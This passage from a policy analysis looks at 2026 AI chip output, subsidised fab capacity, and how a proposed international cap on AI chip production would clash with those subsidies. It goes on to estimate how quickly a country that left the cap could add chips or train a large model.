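The supply of logic wafers was the easiest limit to overcome in 2024 and 2025, because AI chip designers could outbid phone makers for them. That gets harder as AI chips take up more of the capacity on 3-nanometre production lines.

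A shortage of EUV machines would slow the opening of new logic and memory lines but would not reduce output from existing ones. A power shortage mainly delays the use of finished chips. Epoch AI counts chips as sold once they are delivered and notes that owners may need more time to bring them online.

Huawei's supply chain is an example of one step outgrowing the others. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that if SMIC gave all its advanced capacity to Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of logic dies a year. But the Chinese memory maker CXMT is expected to produce about 2.2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026. The Institute for Progress calculates in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that this is enough for 275,000 Ascend 910Cs, at eight stacks each. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, assumed that Huawei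 would make two million AI chips in 2026, which it considered very aggressive. Huawei would need about seven times CXMT's output, less whatever foreign memory it has stockpiled or can smuggle in.

Governments can't easily aim subsidies at the scarcest step, because fabs take years to build and the scarcest step keeps changing. American officials put 59% of the grants into leading-edge logic and less than 5% into packaging before memory became the main limit. SK hynix's subsidised packaging plant for HBM will not open until 2028, after the shortage is expected to end. Some of the new logic fabs may be better timed, if logic has become the main limit when they open.

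### How many AI chips will companies make in 2026?

The figure that Feith gave the Senate for American-designed chips in 2026, 6.89 million B300-equivalents, is a projection from past sales and does not come from a count of fabs or orders. The Institute for Progress estimated that the stock of Nvidia chips would be 3.34 million B300-equivalents at the end of 2025, then assumed that it would grow 2.3-fold during 2026, to 7.68 million. To add the other American designers, it divided Nvidia's production by 0.63, the company's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging:

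(7.68 million − 3.34 million) ÷ 0.63 ≈ 6.89 million

The result depends heavily on the assumed growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If the stock of Nvidia computing power tripled in 2026, the same method would give 10.6 million.

The estimate also converts chips into H100 equivalents differently from Epoch AI. The Institute for Progress counts 6.89 million B300s as 26.1 million H100s, or about 3.8 each, using a measure that multiplies a chip's operations by the number of bits in each one. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations, which makes a B300 worth about 2.5 H100s, so the total would be about 17 million H100s if every chip were a B300. Other designs convert differently, so the true equivalent is probably between 17 and 26 million.

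Epoch AI's data give a higher total. According to Voronoi, which charts that data, the five largest designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 26% a quarter. If that continued, shipments would be 5.7, 7.1, 9.0 and 11.3 million in the four quarters of 2026, or about 33 million for the year.

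Two checks support an estimate of that size. At the same rate of growth, Google's shipments would have reached 1.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of its findings, puts shipments of Google's chips through its partner Broadcom at 2 million for that quarter. Memory supply implies a similar limit. TrendForce has forecast world HBM shipments of 30 billion gigabits in 2026, or 3.75 billion gigabytes. If none went to waste, that would supply 13 million B300s at 288 gigabytes each, or about 33 million H100-equivalents.

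The October 2025 estimate that Feith cited was therefore probably too low. His broader point about China still holds, since a higher American total makes Huawei's share smaller. Some of Huawei's recent output may also reflect stockpiled foreign parts rather than Chinese capacity. The Institute for Progress reports that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip has found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

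### How much capacity have companies planned to 2030?

Leading-edge production was growing quickly before most of the subsidised fabs opened. Epoch AI estimates world output of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue by its prices and scaling up to include other companies. Its estimate rose from about 466,000 wafers in the first quarter of 2024 to 1,085,000 (about 360,000 a month) in the last quarter of 2025. The method measures wafers sold, not capacity, so some of the increase may have come from fuller use of existing lines.

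The table lists the leading-edge projects described earlier that have a published or reported figure. It leaves out TSMC's third Arizona fab, Intel's fabs and the EU's proposed fab, whose plans include no figure. It also leaves out China, whose advanced lines use older processes and whose targets look doubtful.

| Project | Planned wafers a month | Production starts |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first two Arizona fabs | 50,000 | First fab running; second in 2027 |
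| Samsung, Taylor | 20,000, possibly 50,000 | 2026 |
| TSMC, second Kumamoto fab | 6,000, possibly 15,000 | December 2028 |
| Rapidus | 25,000 within a year of starting | Fiscal 2027 |
| TSMC, three 2 nm fabs in Taiwan | 45,000–60,000 | None given |
| Total | 146,000–200,000 | |

The total equals 40–55% of world output at the end of 2025. Growth to 2030 will almost certainly be higher, because output rose by 30% in 2025 alone. TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity could grow from about 130,000 wafers a month in late 2025 to between 140,000 and 200,000 by the end of 2026, according to estimates collected by the Institute for Progress. Part of that increase comes from converting older 5- and 4-nanometre lines, which makes better chips possible without adding wafers.

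The projects outside Taiwan, which receive most of the direct subsidies, account for 101,000 to 140,000 of the planned wafers a month. In 2025 the four large American designers used about 12% of roughly 3.3 million leading-edge wafers, and companies sold about 13 million H100-equivalents, or about 33 for each wafer used. If the projects outside Taiwan made only AI chips at that rate, they would produce 40 to 55 million H100-equivalents a year, more than the world is likely to make in 2026. That would take far more HBM and packaging than anyone can supply today, and many of the wafers will go into phones and PCs instead.

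### Is there a glut?

AI chips are in short supply in 2026. Wei's figure of three times capacity may exaggerate the shortage, because customers who expect rationing have reason to request more than they need. But customers are also offering higher prices and money for new factories, which is harder to explain as a tactic. The value of worldwide chip sales was 79.2% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service, though part of the rise reflects higher prices.

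Unsold chips can pile up during a shortage. At the end of 2025, Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s, a model from its previous generation. Its combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Customers wanted the newer Blackwell chips, and Epoch AI thinks Nvidia probably meant to sell the H200s in China once the rules allowed it. The median price of renting an H200 still rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 over 2025, according to the Institute for Progress, so computing power was not in surplus.

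Past shortages have sometimes ended before the factories meant to relieve them were ready. Congress passed the CHIPS Act during the shortage of 2021 and 2022. By December 2024, Microchip, which makes older types of chips, had put workers in Oregon on leave and planned to close a factory in Arizona. It halted its application for $162 million in federal grants, according to TrendForce. The same could happen with AI chips, since many of the factories now under construction will open between 2027 and 2030.

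Companies are building for growth, so the new fabs could lack orders even if demand only levelled off. Growth in new AI computing power has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. A commercial glut later in the decade is plausible, but nothing in the 2026 market shows that one has begun.

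### How much would stand idle under a cap?

A cap at replacement level would let companies make only as many AI chips as owners retire. If companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and sell another 33 million in 2026, the stock will be about 53 million at the start of 2027. Output will then be 11.3 million a quarter, or 45 million a year. Because production is so tight, that rate is a fair measure of the industry's capacity for AI chips.

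Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that the exact figure is controversial. If the chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, owners will retire 8.8 million H100-equivalents a year, and 80% of AI chip capacity will be idle. If they last three years, owners will retire 17.7 million a year, and 61% will be idle. If the stock could also grow by 10% a year, the idle share would fall to 69% with a six-year life and 49% with a three-year life.

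The table assumes that every chip lasts exactly three years and that capacity stays at 45 million H100-equivalents a year. Because most chips are new, a cap based on actual retirements would at first leave more capacity idle than the table shows.

| Year | Chips retired, in H100-equivalents | Share of AI chip capacity idle |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5 million, sold in 2024 | 89% |
| 2028 | 13 million, sold in 2025 | 71% |
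| 2029 | 33 million, sold in 2026 | 27% |

Retirements would then fall back to 5 million in 2030, when the few chips made in 2027 wore out. The council setting the cap would probably want to average over several years, to avoid closing and reopening the same lines. If chips lasted six years, nearly all the capacity would be idle until 2030, because companies sold only about 2 million H100-equivalents before 2024.

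The American, European and Japanese grants would account for very little of this surplus. Most of the fabs that make AI chips in 2026 are in Taiwan and South Korea, which support their chipmakers mainly through tax credits. Even if none of the subsidised fabs elsewhere added to world capacity, a cap would leave more than half of the industry's AI chip capacity unused. New fabs would increase the surplus. The projects outside Taiwan in the earlier table could alone make at least twice as many AI chips as a replacement-level cap would allow.

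Logic and memory lines could switch to other products, but packaging lines mostly could not. If AI chip output fell by 80%, about half of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers would need new buyers, and about 100,000 wafers a month of its CoWoS packaging capacity might go unused. Amkor's subsidised packaging plant in Arizona, due to open in 2028, would have to compete with TSMC's idle packaging lines for the few AI chips the cap allowed.

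## In what ways do subsidies and a cap work against each other?

Subsidies for fabs conflict with a cap on AI chip output in five ways. Two, over the volume of chips and over politics, would arise under any cap. The conflicts over research and equipment come from other clauses of the 2025 draft agreement, so negotiators could soften those clauses and still have a cap. The fifth conflict, over the number of sites, matters mainly for inspections and diplomacy.

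| Conflict | Where it comes from | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Any cap | Strong for packaging, moderate for logic and memory |
| Number of sites | The need for inspections and agreement | Weak among American allies, stronger where China builds its own supply chain |
| Research | Article VIII of the draft | Strong as worded, but officials could narrow it |
| Equipment | Article VI of the draft | Strong for fabs that do not yet have their machines |
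| Politics | Any cap | Probably strong, though the evidence is indirect |

### Idle fabs lose money

The owner of a fab pays for the building and machines whether or not they are in use. In the earlier invented example, a fab in Arizona cost $20 billion, or $13 billion after the American tax credit. Suppose it can start 20,000 wafers a month and the owner spreads the cost over ten years.

| Share of capacity in use | Building and equipment cost per wafer, no credit | With the credit |
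|---|---|---|
| All | $8,300 | $5,400 |
| Half | $16,700 | $10,800 |
| One-fifth | $41,700 | $27,100 |

The credit offsets only part of the loss. At half capacity, the subsidised fab still costs more per wafer than an unsubsidised one at full capacity.

Higher prices could cover much of that loss. At 19 large chips per wafer, running the subsidised fab at one-fifth of capacity adds about $1,100 to the cost of each chip, less than half the roughly $2,900 cost of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in an Nvidia B200. If a cap made AI chips scarcer, buyers would probably pay the extra $1,100, but chip designers might keep most of the higher price rather than pass it on to the fabs.

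The idle capacity would be spread unevenly. Most designers of AI chips prefer TSMC's processes, and under a tight cap TSMC could fill all their orders from Taiwan. Rapidus and the EU's proposed fab are counting partly on demand that TSMC cannot meet, so they might get almost no AI work. The governments that had paid the largest share of their fabs' costs could then have the least-used fabs, and they would probably demand a national quota.

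Some subsidy agreements also require production. Milestones in American agreements can include minimum output, and the fabs Japan has approved must keep producing for at least ten years. Under a cap, a logic fab could meet such terms by making phone processors, but a plant built to package AI chips might not be able to.

Inspectors would have reason to keep watching a chip plant that switched to other products, because a leading-edge logic line that makes phone processors can go back to making AI chips. But under the 2025 draft, monitoring ends once officials have overseen the plant's conversion to another use.

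### More sites, and more governments to persuade

Most advanced AI chips pass through a few factories, so officials can track new chips far more easily than chips already sold. Inspectors can count chips as they leave these plants, and can also check the few makers of EUV machines and HBM. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett calls this concentration "a governance asset that should be actively preserved". He thinks governments would find it difficult to regain the ability to track new production once they had lost it. He recommends export controls to stop chipmaking from spreading. At a minimum, he would let chipmaking equipment go only to places likely to comply with a future inspection system.

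Subsidies make production less concentrated. The American and Japanese projects described earlier would build or enlarge about a dozen sites for leading-edge logic, memory and packaging, and the EU wants to add at least one more. That is still a small number to inspect compared with the more than 700 declared nuclear facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors, as Scher and colleagues note. TSMC would run several of the new chip plants, and all the leading-edge logic fabs would need ASML's machines.

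Japan and the EU would probably meet Barnett's condition about complying with inspections. The United States is less certain to, since President Trump has rejected a slowdown in AI.

Spreading fabs across more countries could also make it harder to agree on a cap. The draft's Executive Council could later admit states other than the United States and China, such as those with particular leverage over AI development. A leading-edge fab would give Japan or the EU a stronger claim to a seat. Because the council decides by consensus, any new member could block a cap.

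China's subsidies do more to weaken concentration, because they help pay for a second set of toolmakers. The export controls that Barnett recommends may also give China another reason to build its own supply chain.

### Public money for research that the draft would restrict

Article VIII of the draft restricts "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components". Japan is paying for such advancements through its research contracts with Rapidus, the EU through its pilot lines, and the United States through its award to xLight for a new EUV light source.

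Officials would decide how much of this work had to stop. Governments could still fund research classed as controlled rather than prohibited, but they would have to monitor it and open it to the coalition's Research Controls division, where every member state would have a representative. Rapidus might therefore have to show work based on IBM's technology to a body that includes Chinese officials. The Japanese and US governments would probably resist that almost as strongly as a ban.

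Even routine engineering could fall under the clause. Engineers who raise a fab's yield increase its chip output without adding machines. This is a normal part of running a fab, so inspectors would struggle to separate it from research.

A cap does not need such a broad clause. If it counted H100-equivalents, a country could not get around it by making better chips. Scher and colleagues also worry that new manufacturing methods could let someone make chips in secret, but that is a weak reason to stop work on a 2-nanometre line in a fab that inspectors already visit. Their concern that efficient chips are easier to hide is more relevant to such a line, because chips made with a finer process usually use less electricity.

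### New fabs would need permission for their machines

The equipment rule would affect Europe's proposed fab most, because the fab has not been built yet and still needs nearly all its machines. If the draft were in force, ASML could not deliver an EUV machine from the Netherlands to a fab elsewhere in the EU without the consent of the United States and China. The council would start with no presumption for or against approval, whereas it would presume refusal for a country outside the agreement.

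Japan's projects are further along, but Rapidus still needs more machines to expand beyond its pilot line, and TSMC has not finished its second Kumamoto fab. The rule would barely affect the Dresden fab, which will make older types of chip.

A single veto could leave a government with an expensive building and no equipment to put in it. As negotiations approached, chipmakers would have a strong incentive to install machines early, even without orders for the chips, so the prospect of a cap could increase capacity before the cap took effect. The two founding members of the council might also trade approvals. China still buys large amounts of foreign equipment, so it could approve a European fab in return for permission to buy more.

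The equipment rule would partly serve as a cap in countries whose fabs are not yet equipped, since a subsidy adds little capacity if the company cannot buy machines. The rule also gives governments a reason to join the agreement. Scher and colleagues point out that members could make and own AI chips without other states acting to stop them.

### Governments that profit from high output

Subsidies also give governments a reason to oppose a cap. The United States owns 9.9% of Intel, Japan is buying shares in Rapidus, and South Korea wants to spend part of its tax windfall from chipmakers on national projects. *The Closing Window* warns that large investments based on continued AI progress will make restraint more costly. Its example is data centres, but the argument applies to fabs too.

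Local politicians also have good reason to defend a fab because it employs thousands of people in one place, even though the workforce is small for a worldwide industry. Scher and colleagues count about 900,000 employees at the main companies that make AI hardware, and many of them work on other products.

Government ownership of shares has a less certain effect. A government that owns shares in a chipmaker might gain from a cap if higher prices made up for lower sales, and it could encourage the company to accept limits. A grant without shares gives officials less influence over the company, but also less financial stake in its sales.

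Governments have sometimes given up equipment they had already paid for. Scher and colleagues recount that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. However, a warship costs its government money every year, whereas a busy fab brings in tax revenue. Fishing is a closer comparison, because it is a profitable industry that governments have subsidised while also limiting its output.

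### What fisheries show

Many governments limit how many fish their fleets may catch, but they also pay for boats and fuel. *Updated estimates and analysis of global fisheries subsidies* puts total subsidies at $35.4 billion in 2018. About 63% of that, or $22.2 billion, went to capacity-enhancing subsidies, which help fleets catch more. The five largest subsidisers were China, the EU, the United States, South Korea and Japan. All five are now paying for chip factories too.

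The previous estimate, for 2009, was $41.4 billion in 2018 dollars. The study attributes the difference partly to better methods, so the lower figure does not show how much governments cut subsidies.

These fishing subsidies let boats keep working when they would otherwise lose money. *Three Countries Could Scuttle WTO's Fishing-Subsidy Limit Agreement*, an opinion article in The Maritime Executive, describes how aid for fuel and shipbuilding keeps distant-water fleets profitable even as fish become scarcer. Pew Charitable Trusts (2025), which campaigns on ocean conservation, calls harmful subsidies a key driver of overfishing. At least 37.7% of fish stocks are now overfished, up from 10% in 1974, according to a World Trade Organization (WTO) note cited in Financial Express' *India adopts WTO pact banning support for illegal fishing*. Growing demand for fish and better fishing technology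 could also have contributed to that rise.

A cap on chip output could fail even if officials know which fabs make the chips, because those fabs would have a reason to under-report their output. Catch limits face the same risk in the Pacific, where most violations come from licensed industrial fleets that under-report their catch or break the terms of their licences, according to The Maritime Executive.

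Governments have been slow to stop the subsidies. WTO members began negotiating in 2001, adopted an agreement in June 2022 and brought it into force in September 2025, after two-thirds of them had accepted it. As World Resources Institute's *WTO Agreement to Tackle Harmful Fisheries Enters into Force* (2025) explains, the agreement bans subsidies for three kinds of fishing:

- illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing;
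- fishing of overfished stocks, unless measures are in place to rebuild them;
- fishing on the high seas where no rules apply.

The WTO's fisheries subsidies agreement does not generally ban subsidies that increase fishing capacity. A second set of negotiations covers those subsidies, but in March 2026 ministers agreed only to keep talking, according to EIN Presswire's *Rules Negotiating Group Chair reports on fisheries subsidies negotiations, next steps*. India wants 25 years to adapt to any new rules. Full negotiations are expected to restart in 2027, according to Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026).

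The fisheries record supports part of the political argument. For decades, governments paid to expand the fishing industry while trying to limit its catch, and when they agreed to act, their agreement covered only the worst cases. But the size of the subsidies does not show that they led governments to set higher catch limits. To test that, researchers would need to compare the limits set by governments that subsidised their fleets heavily with those set by governments that did not.

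Fishing also differs from chipmaking in ways that matter for a cap:

- **Fishing fleets benefit from limits in the long run.** If boats catch too many fish, there are fewer left for everyone. Making a chip does not use up a shared stock in that way, so chipmakers have less reason to accept a limit.
- **Fabs are much easier to inspect.** A few dozen plants make advanced chips and stay in one place, while fishing boats are numerous and mobile.
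- **Far more people depend on fishing.** The Maritime Executive puts the number seeking a living from catching or processing fish at more than 600 million.
- **Fuel subsidies make every trip cheaper.** Most chip subsidies help pay for construction. Once a fab is running, the subsidy does not lower the cost of making one more wafer.

A chip cap would probably be easier to enforce than catch limits, because chip production is easier to inspect and employs fewer people, but it would probably be harder to agree on, because chipmakers would get no long-term benefit from it.

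### Secure supply does not have to mean more chips

Governments subsidise fabs partly to protect their chip supply in case a war or blockade cuts off Taiwan. They could meet that aim by moving production to their own territory, without increasing the world total. Under a global cap, each new wafer of AI chips made in Arizona could replace one made in Taiwan.

Moving production out of Taiwan might even make governments more willing to accept a cap. As long as Taiwan makes most AI chips, every other country has a reason to stockpile them in case of war, and a cap would make that harder. A country with its own fab could expect at least some new chips during a crisis, so it might need a smaller stockpile.

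Building fabs outside Taiwan would help mainly before a war between the United States and China, by making governments less afraid of losing their chip supply. It would not protect the agreement from the war. *The Closing Window* warns that such a war could prevent cooperation on AI altogether and make both sides more eager for advanced systems.

Without a cap, new fabs outside Taiwan are likely to add to world output even if they reduce dependence on the island, because TSMC is still expanding there.

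### Can a country seek both restraint and more fabs?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a detailed case for combining domestic chipmaking with restraint. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a plan with three parts. One is deterrence, which they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If a country raced to build superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it. Rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage the project, and large data centres are hard to protect from cyberattacks or missiles. Knowing this, governments might not start such a project.

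Another part would keep AI chips away from terrorists and rogue states. Sellers would need licences, officials would track each advanced chip, and inspectors would confirm the disposal of old ones. These measures resemble the tracking rules in the 2025 draft, so they could help governments enforce a cap if they later wanted one.

The third part is competitiveness, which includes subsidies for domestic fabs. Hendrycks and colleagues write that many analysts see at least a 10% chance that China will invade Taiwan within a decade. An invasion would hurt Western AI more than Chinese AI, because China is building its own chip industry. They estimate that China spends the equivalent of a whole CHIPS Act on that industry every year, a figure that must include much more than the Big Fund. They want governments to pay the extra cost of building fabs domestically.

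They do not propose an output cap. They expect a country's economic power to depend increasingly on how many AI chips it has, and they count a larger supply as a benefit of domestic manufacturing. They also suggest it would be safer for the great powers to compete in chip production than to race for exclusive control of advanced AI.

They also reject a voluntary moratorium on AI development. They argue that armies want the capabilities it would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The 2025 draft tries to answer the second objection with inspectors and chip tracking, but its inspectors could do little if a government openly changed its mind and sought those capabilities.

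The plan by Hendrycks and colleagues therefore shows that a government can consistently support domestic fabs while limiting how AI is used, but not that it can do so while limiting how many chips companies make. The plan may also become less stable as countries build more fabs. Deterrence depends on rivals being able to find and disable a dangerous project, which would be harder if a country with more chips spread its work across more data centres. Tampering with chip fabs, which the plan lists as a possible form of sabotage, would also be harder against a country with many fabs.

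Domestic fabs and an output cap could still coexist if governments wanted only a modest supply of their own chips, but the two policies would conflict over spare capacity. A fab kept as insurance against a war is useful because it can quickly make more chips, and the cap in the 2025 draft is meant to limit that ability.

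## How fast could idle fabs add AI chips if a country left a cap?

A country that openly left a cap on AI chip output could probably get extra chips from its spare production lines within six to nine months, as long as those lines had been making other products while the cap was in force. A new fab would take three to five years. The country would also still have its existing AI chips, which would matter much more than its spare lines for a single large training run.

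Breakout time is how long a government needs to build forbidden AI once it has decided to try. It has to obtain chips, install them, do the research and train the system. Spare fabs speed up only the supply of chips. A government that leaves the cap openly can run its fabs at full speed, because it no longer has to hide production from inspectors.

### From a new wafer to a finished chip

Making an AI chip takes months even on a line that is already running. ECIA, a trade association for the electronic components industry, says chip manufacturing takes from 12 weeks to more than six months, depending on the complexity of the process and packaging. Epoch AI estimates that turning a finished logic wafer into a shipped chip takes about 10 more weeks, mostly for packaging, assembly and testing. Twelve weeks for the wafer plus ten for the rest would be about five months. Another Epoch AI analysis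 allows only 16 weeks between making the logic dies and shipping the chip. But leading-edge wafers go through more steps than simple ones, so six months seems a fair working estimate.

HBM has to be ready before packaging begins. If memory makers had switched back to ordinary DRAM under the cap, they would have to start new HBM wafers too, and memory could delay the first extra chips as much as logic could.

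Part-finished chips would be ready sooner than new ones. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held $8.8 billion of part-finished products, valued at cost, and Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of the chips among them had already reached packaging. Fewer chips would be in progress under a cap, but a limit on finished AI chips might not stop a country from stockpiling logic dies and memory stacks. Inspectors would see the stockpile, since the 2025 draft agreement has them monitor both logic and memory fabs. If the country then left, it could turn the parts into finished chips in about two months, as fast as its packaging lines allowed.

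How fast a running line can switch to AI chips depends mostly on what it made before. A fab that makes phone processors on the right process already has the machines and staff, and mainly needs new masks, the patterned plates used to print the chip's circuits. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC converts older lines to 3-nanometre production and shares capacity among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre processes.

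One recent case of a company trying to switch lines back involves the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China. In April 2025 the United States banned sales of the chip, and Nvidia cancelled its orders and gave up its production slots at TSMC. By July, when the US government promised to allow sales again, TSMC had given the lines to other products. TrendForce (2025) relayed a press report that restarting production could take up to nine months. Windows Central attributes that estimate to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and reports that Nvidia ordered 300,000 more H20s although it still had at least 600,000 in stock.

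A country leaving a cap might need less than nine months, because some of that delay probably came from other customers' orders, and a government could tell its fabs to make AI chips first. But it might also need longer. TSMC had stopped making the H20 only a few months earlier, while after ten years under a cap, engineers might have to bring an unfamiliar design into production.

### Restarting a fab and building one

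A mothballed fab has stopped work but still has its machines. No chipmaker appears to have published how long it takes to restart a leading-edge one, so any estimate has to be based on new fabs. In April 2026, C.C. Wei of TSMC told investors that a new fab takes two to three years to build. SemiWiki quotes him as adding "another one to two years to ramp it up", which means raising production and yields to normal levels.

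The owner of a mothballed fab could skip construction but would have to repeat some of the production ramp. If the company had kept its engineers and kept the machines powered and serviced, restarting might take little longer than switching a running line to AI chips. If it had turned everything off and let the staff go, one to two years seems more likely. A country that had closed its fabs for years might also struggle to find people who could install and run the equipment, as TSMC did in Arizona.

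A cap could therefore leave logic fabs readier for a breakout than packaging plants, because phone and PC chips would keep logic machines running and their staff in practice while more of the packaging lines sat idle. However, companies can replace packaging capacity faster than logic capacity. According to trade estimates collected by Epoch AI, TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity more than doubled during 2024.

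Building and ramping up a new fab takes three to five years, according to Wei's figures. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the same range for building a fab. TrendForce reports that Wei expects TSMC's 2026 investment to add little to output that year and only marginally more in 2027.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a shorter time. Its parameters imply that chipmakers can expand capacity substantially in just under two years under normal conditions, perhaps because they can extend existing sites. In the model, doubling the pace of expansion would raise the extra costs of expanding fast about sixteenfold, compared with fourfold for ordinary buildings and machinery. These are modelling assumptions, but they fit Wei's complaint that the supply of chipmaking machines is very tight. A government could outbid other buyers for machines, but it could not quickly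 get toolmakers to build many more.

| Starting point | Time until extra chips ship | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies and HBM already made | About 2 months | Epoch AI |
| Line running on other products | About 6 months, perhaps 9 | ECIA, Epoch AI and the H20 case |
| Mothballed fab | About 9 months to 2 years | Estimate from the rows above and below |
| New fab | 3 to 5 years | Wei's figures |

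### How quickly would the stock grow?

The time a country needs to gain a given number of chips has two parts, the wait for the first chips and the time to make the rest:

time = lead time + (number of chips ÷ monthly output)

The scarcest input sets the monthly output. A country with enough logic capacity for 2 million chips a month, enough packaging for 1 million and enough HBM for 500,000 can make only 500,000 a month. With a lead time of six months, it would have its first million extra chips after eight months. If it first had to spend four years building a fab, it would have them after four years and two months. When the number of chips is modest, lead time accounts for nearly all of the wait.

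For very large numbers of chips, production and retirement rates matter more, because the stock grows each year by output minus the number that owners retire.

Suppose one country has 20 million AI chips of equal power. Each lasts five years and their ages are evenly spread, so owners retire 4 million a year. The cap allows 4 million new chips a year, which keeps the stock constant. The country then leaves the agreement and runs its fabs at full capacity, while retirements stay at 4 million a year.

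| Full capacity, chips a year | Growth in the stock, chips a year | Time to double the stock, after the lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | None | Never |
| 7 million | 3 million | 6.7 years |
| 12 million | 8 million | 2.5 years |
| 24 million | 20 million | 1 year |

The first few million chips of spare capacity shorten the doubling time the most. Going from 7 million to 12 million chips a year shortens it by more than four years, while adding another 12 million shortens it by only a year and a half.

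The figure of 6.7 years is too optimistic for the country, because retirements would not stay constant that long. If every chip lasts exactly five years, the extra chips made in the first year after withdrawal wear out in the sixth. From then on owners retire 7 million a year, as many as the fabs make, and the stock levels off at 35 million without doubling. The other two results stand, because in those cases the stock doubles before any new chips wear out.

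At the end of 2026 the industry will be closer to the bottom of the table than the top. If the world then has about 53 million H100-equivalents, can make 45 million a year and retires 8.8 million a year (the earlier estimate for a six-year life), a group of countries that controlled all the chips and fabs could double the stock in about a year and a half. They would also need somewhere to put the new chips, and the doubled stock would use roughly twice the electricity unless the new chips were more efficient.

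### One training run needs few new chips

Doubling the world's stock is a poor measure of what a country would need for one dangerous AI system. Consider a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in the 2025 draft. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at the precision that the draft uses for its unit. In practice a large training run gets less from each chip, and 40% is a reasonable assumption. Over 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, one H100 would perform:

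989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7.78 million ≈ 3.08 × 10²¹ operations

Dividing 10²⁶ by that number gives about 32,500 H100s, which is within the range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips that *The Closing Window* gives for training a leading model.

Chipmakers produce that much computing power in less than a day, even at the lowest estimate of 2026 output given earlier (17 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 47,000 a day). In the invented case, the country would make 32,500 chips in three days while obeying the cap, and would already own more than 600 times that many.

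Spare fabs would not help the country finish this run sooner, because it would have to wait six months for new chips before it could begin. With chips it already had, it could start once it had expelled the inspectors and prepared a data centre, and finish about three months later.

### Do existing chips make spare capacity irrelevant?

The calculation supports the objection that capping chip production gives other governments little extra time if a country already has enough chips for a breakout. Scher and colleagues raise a version of this problem when they discuss the draft agreement, noting that as long as AI chips exist, a country that flouted it might succeed before others could intervene.

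The draft includes some ways to make existing chips harder to use. Its technical body could require slow connections between chips, which are enough to run finished AI systems but not to train large ones. A country that left would then have to rewire its data centres before it could train large systems. Scher and colleagues also describe stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. New chips could carry locks that stop them working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. Governments could also keep important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement. Any of these would reduce the value of the country's existing chips, and the locks would also cover chips made after it left, unless it could remove the locks from the design.

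Without such measures, the objection holds for a wide range of projects. A country that is short of chips can train for longer. In the table below, the country from the invented case devotes all 20 million chips to one project. Each chip is counted as an H100 running at 40% of its full speed. New chips start arriving after six months and are put to work at once.

| Operations needed | With the existing stock | Capacity 7 million a year | Capacity 12 million | Capacity 24 million |
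|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| 10²⁹ | 146 days | 146 days | 146 days | 146 days |
| 10³⁰ | 4.0 years | 3.4 years | 2.9 years | 2.3 years |

Projects of up to 10²⁹ operations finish before the first extra chip arrives. Spare capacity speeds up only the largest project, and a sixfold increase in output over the cap cuts its time by less than half.

Projects of that size may not be far away. The *International AI Safety Report* projected that existing growth rates would lead by 2030 to training runs with 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. GPT-4's training is usually estimated at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so such a run would need about 2 × 10²⁹. No developer has come close to coordinating 20 million chips on one task, so the true time would be longer than the table shows. Developers also need chips for experiments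 and for running the finished system, which helps explain why, by an estimate cited in the same report, a single AI company may own 10% to 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips.

*The Closing Window*, however, cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest of those rates, a project that needed 10³⁰ operations would need 10²⁹ about two years later, which the existing stock of chips could perform in five months. Restrictions on research might slow that progress, but a government that had left the agreement could also resume the research.

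Spare capacity matters much more to a country with few chips. With 1 million chips instead of 20 million, a country would need eight years to complete a project of 10²⁹ operations. If its fabs could add another million chips a year after the first six months, the project would take three and a half years. Governments would therefore need to know how many working chips a country had to judge how much its fab capacity mattered.

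The age of the stock matters for the same reason. A cap at replacement level would keep the number of chips constant, so existing chips would always offer a quicker route to breakout than idle fabs. Under a complete ban on production, the stock would shrink. If owners retired 4 million chips a year, the 20 million would fall to 8 million after three years and to none after five. Some would last longer in practice, because owners often retire working chips when better ones become available, and under a ban they would have reason to keep them. But after a long ban, or years under a cap well below replacement, a country would depend on its fabs for almost any large project.

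Stockpiling could delay that point. *The Closing Window* warns that governments expecting a ban on advanced AI might build up chips beforehand. Stored chips avoid wear from use, though they still become outdated. If a cap were negotiated slowly and in public, it could begin with a larger stock of chips than the growth figures suggest, and the fabs would then matter less for several years.

### Should idle fabs stay standing?

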